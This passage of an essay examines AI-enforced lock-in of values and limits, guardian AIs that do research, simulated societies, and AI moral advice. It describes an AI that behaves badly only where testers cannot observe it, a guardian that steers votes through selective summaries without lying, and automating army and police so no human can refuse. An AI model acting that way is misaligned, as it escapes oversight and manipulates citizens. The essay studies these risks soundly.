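2. It keeps many copies. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 330,000 cases. The majority of five will be wrong about once in 100 million. Copies in distant places protect against local disasters.
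3. It checks for drift, because an AI's values might change as it learns. For an important decision, the institution starts fresh copies of the original AI, gives them the evidence in different orders and compares their verdicts. Copies that know less also supervise those that know more.
4. It automates the army, the police and other essential services, so that no human can bring it down by refusing to obey.

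Together, these steps would remove many of the causes that ended past regimes, such as a ruler's death or a mutiny. Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution could survive on Earth for millions of years. They are especially confident if the institution accepts stagnation, because it would then rarely have to apply its values to anything new. It could even preserve incoherent values by preventing the philosophical work that would reveal the incoherence.

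The same methods could protect people's ability to change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that could be changed only through a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. MacAskill takes a similar view in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), where he now treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", a society that is on track for a very good future without yet knowing what that future is. It would keep many options open, but its way of deciding would be hard to overturn. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he compares this to the American Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process that left room for experiment.

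The comparison also shows how hard it is to lock in a process without also locking in particular policies. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the slave trade before 1808 and protected that clause from amendment until then.

An institution that wanted to stay open would also have to change the third step, because a check for drift can flag learning as corruption. Suppose an AI judge with the values of 1800 read a century of arguments and decided that married women should own property. A copy of the judge that had not read those arguments might report that something had gone wrong with the original. An open institution would have to accept conclusions that its founders would have hated, as long as people reached them in an approved way.

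Who makes the decisions would also matter. Lukas Gloor, quoted by MichaelA, warns against relying too much on the wisdom of later generations. If careful and compassionate people are in control, most of the worst outcomes have already been avoided. Reflection cannot prevent the greater danger, which is that such people never gain control.

### AI systems as researchers

If the limit applies to AI itself, it might ban the systems best able to do the missing research. People would then have to use older models, license a few exceptions or rely on the guardian AI.

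Recent work in mathematics suggests how much a capable AI system might contribute. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro. A panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted said the manuscripts included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but did not endorse them.

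Many of these results may turn out to be wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within 24 hours. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected the other two, and OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it had released about half of the results without full verification.

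Still, a mathematical proof is unusually easy to check, because everything the reader needs is on the page. OpenAI also released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each logical step. People have to confirm that the formal statement means what its author claims, and some mathematicians doubt that the proofs are clear enough for others to build on. But if the results hold up, mathematics could advance quickly even under a ban on all more powerful AI. A proof can't settle whether a banned technology is safe, because that depends on how real organisms and societies behave.

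AI systems have done less well at research that has no such check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and the authors may have preferred their own answers, but the study suggests that AI can carry out experiments before it can reliably judge what they show.

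AI may also lead scientists to study fewer subjects. Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 5 per cent narrower, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22 per cent less. One likely reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful. Ambitious scientists may have adopted AI sooner, which would explain some of their success. Most of the papers are also older than today's systems. But if AI does favour subjects with plenty of data, AI-assisted research would tend to neglect a technology that had been banned and unused for decades.

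A guardian AI could fill that gap by doing the dangerous research itself. It could run tests in sealed laboratories, keep the methods secret and release only the results, such as a vaccine or a finding that a technology is safe. This would ease some of the worst effects of a ban, because the expertise would not disappear when human specialists retired.

People would have to decide how far to trust the conclusions. Suppose they start with a 20 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that the guardian recognises every dangerous technology but reports half of the safe ones as dangerous too, because its designers built it to prevent disasters. A report of danger would then raise the estimate only to 33 per cent, and people would keep half of their bans on safe technologies. If the guardian reported every technology as dangerous, people would learn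 nothing from its reports.

People could measure this bias by asking the guardian to assess technologies whose safety they already knew, without telling it which assessments were tests. But good results on those tests would not prove that its reports on banned research were reliable. Finnveden and colleagues similarly note that an AI system might behave badly only in situations it recognised as ones its testers could not create.

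### Simulated societies

An AI could simulate a technology's effects instead of testing it on real people. Engineers trust simulations of aircraft wings because they have compared similar simulations with real wings. But researchers could not make that comparison for a society living with a technology that nobody had used.

The birth control pill shows how such a simulation could go wrong. A model built in the 1950s might have assumed that teenagers would have sex as often as before, and predicted far fewer births. In fact more teenagers began to have sex. Another model might have predicted this change, but in 1955 no data would have shown which model was right. Fudenberg and Levine's condition for trusting a theory over experience is that the theory's basic quantities stay constant. This condition is hardest to meet when an invention changes what people want.

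A much more detailed simulation might avoid this by including artificial people who respond as real ones would. Stocker cites an estimate that all human thinking in history took about 10^36 operations. He adds that a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 operations a second, enough to repeat all that thinking in a millionth of a second. He mentions this as a way to finish the long reflection in days. But any serious limit on AI would forbid such a computer. Even with one, programmers would have to know enough about real people to copy them faithfully.

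If simulated people were faithful copies of real ones, they might also be able to suffer. An AI testing whether a technology makes people miserable would have to make simulated people miserable, and they could neither consent to the experiment nor leave it. Stocker asks what would happen if people could reach the long reflection only by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs. The philosophers who benefited might be slow to recognise these AIs as victims.

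Finnveden and colleagues raise a related concern about their own proposals, that repeatedly testing and resetting human minds would be seriously wrong. They suggest that designers might create AI minds that such treatment does not harm. Such minds could still help predict what people would buy or how they would vote, but they would be a much poorer guide to whether a new way of life would make people unhappy, which people often most need to know before revising a limit.

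### Moral advice from AI, and control of the facts

MacAskill would let AI contribute to moral philosophy as well as science. He thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. He would prefer AI systems to offer arguments, and perhaps create new moral experiences, while people make the judgements. People might transfer some decisions to AI very gradually.

This arrangement works only if people can judge the arguments well. Dai lists being easily misled by plausible arguments among human flaws, and a capable AI could produce such arguments for almost any conclusion. One of his readers also warns that a few AI systems doing much of society's thinking would all tend to miss the same things, whereas moral ideas have improved partly because many people with different blind spots criticised each other.

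People also need accurate facts to apply a moral argument to a limit. Finnveden and colleagues observe that there may be many ways to summarise a complicated situation, and that different summaries could lead the same judge to different verdicts. Under a worldwide limit, most of the evidence about banned technologies would come from the guardian AI. It could influence a vote without stating anything false, for example by describing every near-disaster in detail and mentioning the possible cures in a single line. The guardian might then steer citizens' decisions even if they kept the full legal right to revise the limit.

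Finnveden and colleagues suggest a precaution for AI judges that could also help human ones. Several panels of citizens could each receive a summary from a different human team or an independently built AI. If the panels reached opposite verdicts, people would know that the choice of summary might have determined the verdicts. But if every summary relied on the guardian's records, they could all contain the same error. To check for this, some outsiders would have to enter the laboratories, examine the original data and repeat a few experiments. They would need training in the science that the limit keeps from everyone else to do this well.
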